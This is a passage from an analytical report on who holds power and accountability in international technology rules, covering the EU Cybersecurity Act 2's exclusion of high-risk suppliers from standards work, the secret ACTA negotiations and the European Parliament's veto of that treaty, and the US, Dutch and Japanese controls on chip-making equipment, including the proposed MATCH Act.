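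They consider the fear of foreign control exaggerated because only 16 Chinese companies belonged to ETSI, about 2 per cent of its members. This is weak evidence about influence, since the figure counts each corporate group once, however many subsidiaries it has enrolled, and does not reflect ETSI's weighted votes.

So far there is no sign that members are leaving ETSI in large numbers. Help Net Security reported in April 2026 that it still had over 900 members. Work may still have slowed, or the members who stayed may have become less interested.

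Baron and Larouche (2023) raise a more fundamental objection in *The European Standardisation System at a Crossroads*. They argue that standards should come from a search for technical consensus that gives every interest due weight, and that democratic voting is the wrong model. They also doubt that "European" is a workable category, because the Commission classifies a company by the location of its controlling shareholder, and foreign-controlled companies have long taken part in European standards work. If the political demands keep growing, they expect standards made for EU law to diverge from those the industry makes for the world market. They would leave the standards organisations unchanged and reform how the Commission requests and reviews standards. Apple, Huawei, Qualcomm and ETSI were among the project's supporters, but the two academics speak only for themselves.

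The reform's democratic claim is also weaker because national standards bodies are often private associations whose officials voters cannot dismiss. These bodies do consult the public in their own countries on draft standards, and governments have some influence over them, but the person who approves a standard is accountable to a Portuguese voter only indirectly.

### The Cybersecurity Act 2

The Cybersecurity Act 2, a bill that the Commission presented on 20 January 2026, goes much further. It would let the Commission designate a foreign country as posing cybersecurity concerns, based on mostly non-technical criteria. According to *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, these include laws on the advance reporting of software flaws, a lack of legal remedies, and hackers whom the state supports or tolerates. The bill names no country, but most observers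 assumed it was aimed at China.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) uses the term "high-risk supplier" for a company that is established in a designated country or controlled by that country's government, by a company there or by one of its nationals. A software firm in Rotterdam could qualify if a Chinese citizen controlled it. High-risk suppliers would lose access to EU funding and public contracts, and mobile operators would have 36 months to remove these suppliers' components from key parts of the network.

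According to DIN (2026), Article 100(4)(a) would bar high-risk suppliers from taking part in developing or assessing European cybersecurity standards, and in consultations or decisions on them. Help Net Security reports that the ban applies to standards the Commission has requested. The 2022 regulation took away companies' votes on certain decisions but let them keep drafting and commenting. Under the new clause, a barred supplier would lose those rights too.

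If the Commission asked for a standard on the security of home cameras, a Chinese manufacturer that sells a million of them in Europe would have to meet the standard or prove in some other way that it complied with the law. But the manufacturer would have no right to point out that a requirement was impossible to test. The WTO's principle of transparency favors giving it that right.

### Who should write security standards?

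Supporters of exclusion argue that inspection has limits because a maker's home government can order it to alter equipment that has already passed every test. In conclusions adopted in 2024, the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, stressed the danger of undue influence by foreign states on suppliers. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. An engineer from one of these companies who learned in a standards committee about an unrepaired weakness in European equipment could be pressured to report that too.

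A participant might also weaken the standard itself. The US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted a method of generating the random numbers on which encryption depends, and both NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain numbers in the specification could have kept a secret key for predicting the method's output. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after leaked documents had pointed to the NSA's role. Supporters of exclusion can cite the case as evidence that a government can work through a standards process. Opponents can reply that outsiders found the problem because the specification was public, although the method stayed in the American standard for seven years after their warning.

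Supporters can add that the EU has already tried a voluntary approach. In 2020 it agreed on recommended measures for 5G security and left governments to apply them. Sweden's minister told colleagues in June 2026 that this had led to fragmentation, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*.

In its response to the bill, published on 15 April 2026, ETSI (2026) argued that EU law should not prohibit contributions to standards at all, and that its own rules already let it deal with security problems case by case. It said any restriction should be proportionate and coordinated with the standards organisations. ETSI appealed to the WTO principles and the EU's existing standards regulation, which both require openness, and cited the American experience with the Entity List as a warning. The parallel is imperfect because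 the American rule kept domestic companies from contributing, whereas the European clause would exclude foreign ones.

ETSI also warned that exclusion might not achieve its purpose. A supplier barred from European work could still help write standards in the ITU, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which often cover the same subjects. Chinese companies take part in ISO and the IEC through China's national body, which the EU cannot exclude. CEN and CENELEC adopt many ISO and IEC standards as European ones, so a requirement that Huawei drafted in Geneva could become part of a European standard, and European companies would have lost the chance to argue with Huawei about it at home. The EU could refuse to adopt such texts, but its manufacturers would then have to build to two standards.

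ETSI would lose contributors from the exclusion, and it also objects to a part of the bill that would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, draft competing technical specifications. But organisations with less to lose shared some of its doubts. DIN accepted the security aim as legitimate but warned of unnecessary barriers to standards work. CEN and CENELEC asked the Commission for talks about the exclusion, according to CADE's *European standards bodies push to keep cybersecurity certification tied to EU standards*. The German electrical industry association, ZVEI, backed a system of trusted suppliers but wanted high-risk status to apply only to companies the EU had named individually and to the firms they control.

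This dispute reflects the conflict between internal and external accountability. Europeans bear the consequences if their networks are insecure. They can vote out a government that leaves those networks exposed, but they cannot hold Huawei to account. Under the delegation model, their representatives are entitled to decide who writes the standards that support European law. Under the participation model, the camera maker has a claim to be heard because the standard governs its products. So do people in other regions, since some ETSI standards, including one on the security of household devices, are used well beyond Europe. A government can be acting accountably to its own voters when it takes away the only hearing these outsiders had.

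The conflict is less severe if different forms of participation are treated separately. Keeping a supplier out of a confidential discussion of unrepaired flaws has a clear security benefit. Denying it a vote prevents it from blocking or forcing through a text, as the 2022 regulation already does for the reserved decisions. The EU's gain from refusing a written comment on a public draft is much less clear, because the committee could reject a bad suggestion and the supplier would learn nothing it could not already read. As drafted, the clause treats all three the same way.

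### A possible case at the WTO

The bill could face a legal challenge from outside the EU. In *Preliminary Thoughts on the European Commission Proposal for the Cybersecurity Act 2.0* (2026), Van den Bossche, a former member of the WTO's Appellate Body, examined how the bill fits WTO law. He finds it surprising and disappointing that the EU has largely ignored the question.

His argument starts from the rules against discrimination. The GATT requires a member to give products from one country any advantage it gives to like products from another, and to treat imports no worse than like domestic goods. Two routers that do the same job are probably "like" products, whoever made them. The EU would probably break both rules if it shut one out of the market because its maker came from a designated country. The treaty on trade in services contains similar duties. A claim under the Agreement on Technical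 Barriers to Trade would be harder to win, because that agreement allows distinctions with a legitimate regulatory purpose.

The EU would then have to rely on exceptions. Van den Bossche thinks it would struggle to prove that the exclusions were necessary for cybersecurity and free of arbitrary discrimination. He also doubts that the security exception would apply, because earlier panels have held that political or economic differences between members do not amount to an emergency in international relations. The EU and China both belong to an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals, so the EU could not avoid a binding decision by appealing to the defunct appeals body.

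That would be unusually strong external accountability, but most of it concerns the sale of products and services. A complaint about standards work alone would have a weaker basis. The WTO's six principles do not give a foreign company a right to a seat in a standards body.

### The governments' retreat

Opposition inside the EU was mostly about who should hold the power to exclude. On 22 May 2026, a Council progress report recorded that governments wanted clearer methods for identifying high-risk suppliers and that several questioned whether the EU had the authority to act, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice had just given these governments an argument by writing, in her opinion on an Estonian case, that each state decides for itself what its security requires. When ministers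 debated the bill on 9 June, Spain and Estonia asked for a role in identifying the risks or the countries, and France wanted proportionate measures.

China objected to the bill from the start. Its commerce ministry questioned the bill's legality in comments to the Commission, and in May a state trade promotion body called the draft unreasonable, according to Xinhua's *China's int'l trade promotion body voices opposition to EU's cybersecurity act revision* (2026). Foreign critics therefore had a formal way to be heard, which Chinese buyers never had in CoCom. China also threatened countermeasures against European businesses.

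In late November the member governments reportedly dropped the power to designate countries. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that they feared economic retaliation. If so, China's market power mattered more than its legal arguments, and a smaller country with the same complaint would probably have failed. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the decision and suggested that failing to name adversaries could reduce the EU's influence.

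Huawei could still be affected, because the EU would assess individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove their equipment, as Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) also reports. The bill is not yet law, and the governments need the European Parliament's agreement on a final text. The change's effect on Article 100(4)(a), which was written for suppliers from designated countries, is unclear. If the clause survives, it would presumably apply only to companies the EU had named individually, and other Chinese firms could stay in the committees. A named company could at least go to court to contest a decision about its own conduct.

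## The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a treaty on how governments should enforce copyrights, trademarks and other intellectual property rights. Eleven parties negotiated it between 2008 and 2010: the United States, Japan, the EU, Australia, Canada, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. Unlike CoCom, ACTA faced a parliamentary vote, and in July 2012 the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39. ACTA has never come into force.

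### Why the negotiators left the WTO

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, sets minimum standards for all members but leaves them a lot of latitude over enforcement. No government has to set up special courts for intellectual property or divert resources to it from ordinary law enforcement. Eckes, Fahey and Kanetake (2012) report in *The Validity of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA)* that developing countries regard this latitude as the key concession they won in the TRIPS negotiations.

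Between 2005 and 2007 the EU, Japan, Switzerland and the United States tried to raise the issue of intellectual property enforcement in the WTO council that oversees TRIPS. Argentina, Brazil, China, Cuba, India and South Africa were among the countries that opposed them. In October 2007 the United States, the EU, Japan and a few others announced that they would negotiate a separate agreement, ACTA. They also bypassed the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for intellectual property. Techdirt's *Leaked State Department Cables*, an openly hostile account, describes ACTA as an "end run" around bodies that had begun to listen to other countries' concerns about strict intellectual property laws.

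According to *The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement in the Public Eye*, a note from the American Society of International Law, enforcement against counterfeiting was not on the formal agenda of the WTO negotiations then under way. The agreement's negotiators could therefore answer that they had not taken the subject away from those talks. But the subject was missing from the WTO's work partly because other members did not want stricter rules.

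All the participants except Mexico and Morocco were rich. China, India and Brazil were absent, although the rules were meant to spread beyond the participants. EU officials maintained that ACTA would change nothing in European law and would export its protections to countries with weaker ones, according to the Associated Press's *EU Parliament rejects ACTA anti-piracy treaty* (2012). Yu, an American law professor, called it a bad "country club agreement". *ACTA as a New Kind of International IP Lawmaking* argues that the talks were an important attempt by rich countries to settle among themselves questions that TRIPS had left open, as well as a case of forum-shifting. The drafts support this view, since they show that the participants disagreed about a great deal.

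Countries excluded from ACTA could still object at the WTO's TRIPS Council. In June 2010, China and India told the council that ACTA would upset the balance of rights and obligations in WTO agreements and disrupt goods in transit. India, Brazil and others raised ACTA again in 2011, citing concerns about access to medicines. ACTA's members had to hear these complaints but had no duty to change the text.

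### From leaks to an official draft

The negotiating parties agreed to keep their papers confidential. WikiLeaks published an early discussion paper on 22 May 2008, before the first formal round began. In March 2009 the European Parliament called on the European Commission, which was negotiating for the EU, to publish all the documents. In April the Office of the US Trade Representative, which conducts American trade talks, released a six-page summary, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Detailed Summary Of Anti-Counterfeiting Treaty Released* (2009). More drafts leaked in 2009 and early 2010.

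*What's (still) wrong with ACTA*, by KEI, a group that campaigned against the treaty, says that the USTR showed the text to hundreds of people from large corporations, either as official trade advisers or under non-disclosure agreements. Companies with this access could comment on clauses that the public could read only if somebody leaked them.

After the Lisbon Treaty took effect on 1 December 2009, the EU could no longer join an agreement like ACTA without the European Parliament's consent, and the Commission had to keep the Parliament fully informed during negotiations. Six political groups invoked these powers in the European Parliament's *Joint motion for a resolution* (2010). They demanded that both the public and members of the Parliament have access to the texts, and threatened to go to court if the Commission withheld information. They also opposed any "three strikes" rule, under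 which people could lose their internet connection after repeated accusations of piracy.

The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 633 votes to 13 on 10 March 2010 (*Resolution on the transparency and state of play*, 2010). The *ENDitorial* from EDRi, a European digital rights group, highlighted a late amendment that instructed the Commission to continue the talks within the limits of existing EU enforcement law. At this stage, members objected more to the secrecy of the talks than to the agreement itself.

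Six weeks later, on 21 April, the negotiators published a draft. It showed rival versions of many clauses but concealed which governments supported each one, so citizens could not tell whether their own government supported a proposal they objected to. A leaked July version, transcribed in La Quadrature du Net's *ACTA 20100713 version consolidated text* (2010), named the countries. The USTR released a nearly complete text on 6 October and the finished one on 15 November, according to USTR's *Previous ACTA Texts*.

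### Internet providers and border seizures

The April draft (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement*, 2010) contained competing proposals on when an internet provider should be liable for its customers' copying. One let a provider limit its liability only if it had a policy against unauthorised material and quickly removed such material after a complaint. The customer could reply that the complaint was a mistake. A cautious provider would have had a reason to remove lawful material too, because ignoring a complaint could cost it money. Another proposal would have obliged governments to let copyright owners obtain from the provider the identity of a customer suspected of unauthorised copying.

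The final text dropped the conditions on providers' liability and made the identity rule optional. Article 27 still required governments to make civil and criminal enforcement available against online infringement, so TorrentFreak's *ACTA Anti-Piracy Treaty Not As Horrible As Feared* (2010) went too far in concluding that the treaty now allowed all kinds of anti-piracy measures but forced none on its members. The criminal provisions also narrowed. The April draft had proposed to treat significant deliberate copying as a crime even if nobody sought to profit from it. The final text required criminal penalties for copying on a commercial scale, which included at least commercial activities for direct or indirect economic advantage.

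One version of the draft applied border measures to goods suspected of infringing any intellectual property right, including patents, even if the goods were only in transit. For example, an Indian company might ship a generic medicine to Brazil through a European port. Under this version, customs officers there could detain the medicine if it was patented in that country, even if it infringed no patent in India or Brazil. The final treaty did not require border measures for patents and let each member decide whether to stop goods in transit. Eckes and colleagues point out that members could still apply border measures to patents, and that the treaty's coverage of other rights at the border was unclear.

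People also feared that border guards would search travellers' laptops and music players for copied songs. The April draft let governments exempt small, non-commercial quantities of goods in personal luggage, but it did not require them to.

Most of these changes went in the direction critics wanted, and public pressure probably contributed to them, but it was not the only cause. Footnotes in the April draft record objections from unnamed delegations to many of the same clauses, so some of the stricter proposals might have failed even if the negotiations had stayed private.

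### The ACTA Committee

ACTA would have had its own governing body, made up of the member governments. The April draft called it an "Oversight" or "Steering" Committee and included an option for it to resolve disputes about the treaty's meaning. In the final version, the ACTA Committee would review how the treaty was working, consider amendments and decide the terms on which new members could join. The draft allowed but did not require the committee to seek advice from people outside government.

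A WTO member that had stayed out of the talks could sign the agreement before May 2013 only if all the participants agreed, and after that it would have to apply to the agreement's committee. China or India could therefore have joined only by accepting a text others had written, on terms the founders set.

The committee could not have amended the treaty alone, because every member had to ratify amendments. The European Parliament would therefore have had another vote. The committee's recommendations and guidelines on enforcement would not have needed ratification, and they could have shaped how officials applied the vaguer clauses.

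### The case for confidentiality

Governments defended the secrecy mainly by saying that trade negotiations are normally confidential and that secrecy did no harm in this case because ACTA would not change existing law. The first argument has some support from a 2012 judgment of the EU's General Court about a different agreement, on sharing bank data with the United States. The court accepted that public participation in negotiations is necessarily restricted. But it also partly annulled the Council of the European Union's refusal to release a legal opinion, because the Council had not shown that disclosing all of it would do harm.

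Critics replied that ACTA was not an ordinary trade agreement. In ordinary trade talks, a government that reveals the lowest tariff it would accept weakens its position in the next round. But ACTA contained no tariffs, and mostly set rules for courts, police and customs officers, which legislatures usually debate in public. Nobody outside the talks could check the promise about existing law without seeing the text.

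The timetable also counts against the negotiators. They met eight times before publishing a draft, then settled almost everything within six months. Publication may have made some concessions harder, but it did not prevent an agreement.

Secrecy also made the agreement harder to defend, because without a public record of the negotiations, lawyers had less evidence of what a vague clause meant. Eckes and colleagues consider ACTA's changes to the law less dangerous than the precedent of adopting restrictive rules through a secretive and exclusive process.

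### The European Parliament's vote

Eight countries signed ACTA on 1 October 2011, and the EU and 22 of its 27 member states followed in January 2012. By then opponents were protesting in the streets. *The Proposed Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement* (Ilias, 2012), a report for the US Congress, lists Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Germany, Latvia, Poland and Slovakia among the governments that suspended ratification or decided not to start it.

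On 22 February the Commission suspended the EU's own ratification and said it would ask the European Court of Justice whether ACTA was compatible with EU law. It made the referral in April, according to IPKat (2012). EurActiv's *EU Parliament Rejects Anti-Piracy Treaty* reports that Karel De Gucht, the trade commissioner, tried to persuade members of the Parliament not to vote before the court had answered. A favourable opinion might have met some of the legal objections, and waiting would have given the protests time to fade.

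The Parliament went ahead with its vote on 4 July, rejecting ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. Five of its committees had already opposed the treaty, and more than 2 million people had signed a petition, according to Jasserand (2012), in *European Parliament*. It was the first time the Parliament had used its Lisbon Treaty power to reject a trade agreement, according to its press release. David Martin, the British member who had led its work on ACTA, said the text was too vague and could endanger citizens' liberties.

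The same Parliament had been friendlier to ACTA in November 2010, when it adopted a resolution that officials described as supportive. The final text was already public by then, but by 2012 a large number of voters had come to care about it. Because the treaty needed Parliament's consent, the protesters had a decision to influence, but members might well have approved it if nobody had protested.

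### Ratification elsewhere

The European Parliament's vote kept only the EU and its member states out of ACTA. The treaty needed six ratifications to come into force, and nine countries outside the EU had signed it, including Mexico, which signed a week after the vote. These nine could have put the treaty into force among themselves, and a supporter quoted by Associated Press expected them to, but only Japan ratified it.

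It is hard to tell how far the European vote discouraged other signatories. In June 2012, a week before the vote, an Australian parliamentary committee advised against ratifying ACTA until an independent study had assessed its costs and benefits. But the committee also saw a real possibility that ACTA would never come into force, and recommended that any later review take account of events in the EU and the United States.

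### What the veto depended on

The European Parliament could stop the EU from joining ACTA because the agreement was a binding treaty and EU law required Parliament's consent. Binding status alone did not guarantee a legislative vote, since in the United States the Bush and Obama administrations treated the same text as an executive agreement, which the president could conclude without Congress. ASIL's *Going It Alone* questions whether the president had this power, because such agreements were supposed to stay within his sole constitutional authority and the Constitution gives Congress authority over copyrights and patents. In March 2012 the State Department's legal adviser argued instead that Congress had called for this kind of international cooperation in a 2008 law. A group of law professors objected that the negotiations had begun before the law was passed.

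The United States had hoped to finish ACTA by the end of 2008, a year before the Lisbon Treaty took effect. If it had succeeded, the European Parliament would probably have had no veto.

An informal arrangement would not have needed the Parliament's consent. CoCom's members avoided their parliaments this way, and Pax Silica, the technology partnership of 2025–26, also rests on a non-binding text. After ACTA, governments have a reason to prefer this form, but it does not suit every purpose. ACTA's members wanted to bind one another on what courts could order and what counted as a crime, which usually requires legislation. Export controls rely mostly on licensing powers that ministers already have, so an informal agreement can be enough to coordinate them. The need for parliamentary consent is therefore least likely to restrain coalitions that require little new law.

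The vote was also a limited check. The Parliament could accept or reject the finished treaty but could not amend it, and the Commission had little reason to involve members while the text could still be changed. The vote did not give the excluded countries a say either. Indian drug makers gained from the rejection, but the pressure on the Parliament had come from Europeans, many of them worried about the internet.

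### Similar rules in later agreements

Trade agreements had gone beyond TRIPS before ACTA, and some bilateral ones with the United States or the EU set stricter standards than ACTA's final text. The next large attempt was the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among Pacific countries whose negotiators also worked in secret. Eckes and colleagues found that an American draft from February 2011 was partly comparable to ACTA. During the talks, Yu argued in *The Alphabet Soup of Transborder Intellectual Property Enforcement* that the TPP was likely to be more dangerous to the public interest than ACTA.

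The finished TPP included rules on internet providers' liability. After the United States withdrew in 2017, the remaining eleven countries suspended those rules and brought most of the agreement into force. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 also included liability rules. It protects providers from some claims if they remove material after a complaint and have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, though Canada could keep its own system. These conditions resemble those that ACTA's negotiators had dropped ten years earlier.

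The US Congress voted on the 2020 agreement but not on ACTA. However, the 2020 agreement also covered cars, farm products and labour rights, so a legislator who disliked its internet rules could reject them only by rejecting the whole agreement. ACTA covered a single subject, which made it much easier to vote down.

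## The American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chip-making equipment

The European Parliament could stop ACTA because it was a treaty. When the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to restrict exports of the machines that make advanced computer chips, they signed no treaty and published no terms. Each government then wrote and published its own rules. In 2026 the US Congress took up a bill that would leave the Dutch and Japanese governments very little say over the next round of controls.

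### Why three countries were enough

A chip is a piece of silicon that can hold billions of tiny switches. Smaller switches do more calculations for the same electricity, which matters for AI because developers train large models on many thousands of chips at once. A factory builds each chip in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the silicon, and other machines coat, etch, clean and inspect it.

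The finest chip patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. ASML and Japan's Nikon make the best of these, called immersion machines, which have a film of water between the lens and the silicon. A factory can make fairly advanced chips with them by exposing a layer several times, but this is slower and causes more defects.

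American companies are strong in etching and inspection, and Tokyo Electron of Japan dominates the coating step. SWP puts the American share of the world's chip-making equipment at 42 per cent. With that share, the United States could delay a new Chinese factory but could not stop Dutch and Japanese firms from replacing some of the American machines. A law firm estimated in a note on JD Supra that American controls alone might have set China's industry back a decade, but that Dutch and Japanese help could have let it recover within a couple of years.

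ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. SWP attributes this to an American campaign that persuaded the Dutch government to block such sales in late 2019. The arguments since then have mostly been about DUV machines.

### The American rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued 139 pages of controls on chips for AI and supercomputing and on the equipment to make advanced chips in China. The controls took effect within two weeks, and the department invited comments afterwards. The controls also barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese factories, even with foreign equipment, so ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Bown wrote in January 2023 that the Biden administration had tried to arrange joint action but had found agreement with the Dutch and the Japanese hard to reach.

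China complained to the WTO about the American controls on 12 December 2022. A WTO case starts with talks between the governments, and China does not appear to have gone on to request a panel. The United States replied, as it had in earlier disputes, that national security was not a matter for the WTO to judge. Even if China had won before a panel, the United States could have blocked the ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which no longer functions.

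### What ministers told the Dutch parliament

Members of the Dutch parliament had started asking questions before the American rules appeared. Laurens Dassen, of the small Volt party, sent his on 16 September 2022 and received an answer on 8 November, a month after the rules, according to the papers of the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2022).

In December 2022 a Dutch newspaper reported that the Netherlands had agreed to restrict exports of chip technology to China. Two members of the D66 party, Alexander Hammelburg and Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, asked whether this was true, why the cabinet had not told parliament, and whether it had consulted the companies affected. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, and the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, replied on 20 December that they could not discuss talks with partner countries "because of the confidentiality" (Tweede Kamer, 2022). They said they would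 report any change of policy, but that none was under consideration "at this moment". They did not answer the question about companies. Asked whether China might bring a WTO case against the Netherlands too, they cited the national security exception and declined to speculate.

The three governments reached their understanding in late January and declined to publicise the specific terms. Rogowsky, a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission, describes it as an informal "mutual understanding" of one another's priorities.

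On 8 March, Schreinemacher announced a change, eleven weeks after denying that one was under consideration. In her letter, printed in Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), she said that the Netherlands would require licences for the most advanced immersion DUV machines and for some deposition equipment, which lays down thin films. She added that talks with "international partners" had also shown that this was necessary. She named Russia, because it could block a Wassenaar proposal, but did not mention China, the United States, Japan or ASML. When a member later asked what the government had agreed with ASML about exports to China, she referred to this letter and to a closed briefing her officials had given the same day, according to Tweede Kamer.

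Members of parliament were better informed than the public record suggests. They had received another confidential briefing on 8 December, and a letter in Tweede Kamer shows that the cabinet had told them confidentially about its chip export policy as early as December 2020. But they could not repeat this in public, so voters could not judge whether they had supervised the minister well. They also did not have to approve the control, because it took the form of a ministerial order. Bown had warned that Dutch and Japanese leaders would need to convince their own voters that such controls served national security, which is difficult if the minister will not say which country the control is about.

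The Dutch cabinet's stated aims also went beyond defence. It wanted to keep Dutch goods out of weapons, avoid strategic dependence on other countries and preserve Dutch technological leadership. A WTO panel might accept the first aim under the security exception, but the third would be much harder to defend because it could justify holding back almost any competitor.

The Dutch government published the order on 30 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September, giving ASML almost six months from the first announcement to prepare. "We've taken this step on national security grounds," the minister said in the government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

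Chinese buyers had no part in this procedure, but China was too important a trading partner to ignore. Schreinemacher (2023) told parliament in April that trade with China had been worth €73 billion in 2021 and that the Netherlands would keep explaining its reasons to Chinese officials. China asked the three governments at a WTO meeting that month whether they had made an agreement and, if so, to notify the other members of it, but they have still not published one.

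### Japan's public comment procedure

Japan was the only one of the three to consult the public before it acted. On 31 March 2023 its trade ministry published a plan to add 23 kinds of chip-making equipment to its control list and accepted comments for about a month. Under Japanese administrative law anyone, including foreign companies, may comment, and the ministry must consider the comments and publish its response. This is close to the right of notice and comment that Grant and Keohane suggest as a modest form of external accountability.

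China's semiconductor industry association objected publicly in April. Japan's final rule, issued in May and in force from 23 July, still covered 23 kinds of equipment. Exporters could use a simplified licence for 42 countries and regions but needed individual permission for China. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan was not targeting any particular country.

The consultation came two months after the understanding with Washington, so it was probably too late to change more than details. A Chinese chipmaker could tell the ministry that an item was badly defined, but could hardly expect the ministry to reopen a deal it would not describe. The controls hurt Tokyo Electron less than it might have feared, as China accounted for more than 40 per cent of its sales in the year to March 2024.

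### The foreign direct product rule

The American government can claim control over a machine built abroad in two main ways. First, a foreign product needs an American licence if controlled American components make up more than a certain share of its value, usually 25 per cent for China. Second, the foreign direct product rule, which the United States used against Russia in 2022, can cover products made directly with American technology or software, as well as products from a plant whose main equipment was made with them. This rule applies only to listed products, buyers or destinations.

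In August 2020, the United States applied the rule to Huawei. A factory in Taipei that had never bought an American component for its chips now needed a licence to sell them to Huawei, because it used American equipment to make them.

ASML's NXT:1980, an immersion DUV machine, shows how a claim of this kind can change an ally's law. ASML assembles it in the Netherlands, with lenses from Germany and a light source from a subsidiary in San Diego. The machine was slightly less precise than the models covered by the Dutch order of 2023, so in September of that year ASML could still ship it to China without a Dutch licence.

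In October 2023 the United States lowered the permitted share of American parts to zero for machines of this class sold to advanced Chinese chip factories. The light source alone then brought the whole machine under American control. But the new rule did not apply if the exporting country had its own controls on the machine. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its order to more DUV machines, including this one. "I've made this decision for reasons of security," said the new trade minister, Reinette Klever, in the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). ASML now had to apply to the Dutch import and export office instead of Washington.

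The Chinese buyer still depended on a licence, but the decision had moved to an official whose minister answers to the Dutch parliament. That is the main benefit for an ally that adopts matching controls. Its companies also avoid explaining their business to a foreign government that looks after their competitors' interests.

In December 2024 the United States issued two foreign direct product rules for chip-making equipment. It added 140 more Chinese organisations to the Entity List at the same time, according to Rogowsky, who dates the rules a year too early. The rule for equipment going to China exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries, but not South Korea or Taiwan. A machine made in Japan could therefore go to China under Japanese rules alone, while a similar one made in South Korea might need an American licence.

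### The effect on Chinese chip-making

China bought far more equipment after the controls than before them. In October 2025 the US House select committee on China reported that the five largest toolmakers (ASML, Tokyo Electron and three American companies) had sold China $38 billion of equipment in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. Rogowsky puts China's share of ASML's revenue at about 15 per cent in the years before the controls. By 2025 it was nearly a third, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Much of this equipment was for ordinary chips, which the controls did not cover. Some was stockpiling, since advance warning of a control helps exporters plan but also gives buyers time to order before it takes effect.

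The controls have not stopped China from making advanced chips, but they have probably limited how many it can make. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone whose main chip was made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, using DUV machines. Companies elsewhere had first mass-produced chips of that class about five years earlier. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells millions. Kessler's department runs the controls, so it had a reason to give a low figure.

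It is hard to say how much of this is due to the 2023 understanding. China's lack of EUV machines, which dates from 2019, may well explain more. The controls may also have a drawback that takes longer to appear. According to Stanciuc, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that further limits would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. Dassen has an interest in the matter, since ASML would lose the sales, but there is some precedent for his warning. SWP recounts that after the United States imposed stricter controls on satellites than other countries in 1999, its share of the market fell from 73 per cent to 25 per cent in a decade. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced working chips.

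### Congress and the MATCH Act

In 2025 the Dutch added some inspection equipment to their control list, while the United States tightened some controls and loosened others. In May the Commerce Department required licences for selling chip-design software to China, and in July it dropped the requirement when China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. In August it let Nvidia and a competitor sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds, according to Rogowsky. An ally that has given up sales for common security may reasonably ask why the United States is relaxing its own controls in exchange for magnets and a share of chip sales.

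Members of Congress were dissatisfied for a different reason. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the department had updated the chip controls every year from 2022 but made no substantive change after December 2024. The senators behind the bill also complained that American restrictions were stronger than those of close allies, which a statement from Senate Democrats said "puts American companies last".

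The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, as introduced in the U.S. Congress in April 2026, would give American officials 150 days to persuade allies to adopt matching controls. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for allies already taking concrete steps. After the deadline, they would have to impose American controls on the equipment of any ally that had not complied.

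The bill covers all immersion DUV machines, however precise. Suppose a Chinese company wants an ASML NXT:1980 for a new factory that will make chips for cars. At present the Dutch government can weigh the risk and grant a licence, and Schreinemacher had told parliament that officials would judge every application individually. To satisfy the bill, the Netherlands would have to adopt a policy of refusing such sales throughout China, except to existing factories with foreign owners. If it kept its own policy, the United States would claim control of the machine on the basis of any American content and block the sale. It could also forbid the use of the San Diego light source in machines for China.

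If the Netherlands adopts the controls, American officials "may" lift their own. If it later relaxes them, the officials "shall" reinstate the American controls within 60 days of finding that it has. A future Dutch parliament could therefore change Dutch law without restoring the trade.

The bill would give Congress extensive information, including a briefing on the diplomacy within 90 days and annual reports on each ally's controls, but it gives foreign governments and companies no right to a hearing. It also carries over an exemption in the 2018 export-control law that spares officials most of the usual duties to consult the public and the usual court review. Court review can matter to foreigners. When the United States put the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi on a list of military companies under another law, a judge called the decision "arbitrary and capricious" and the government reversed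 it, according to SWP.

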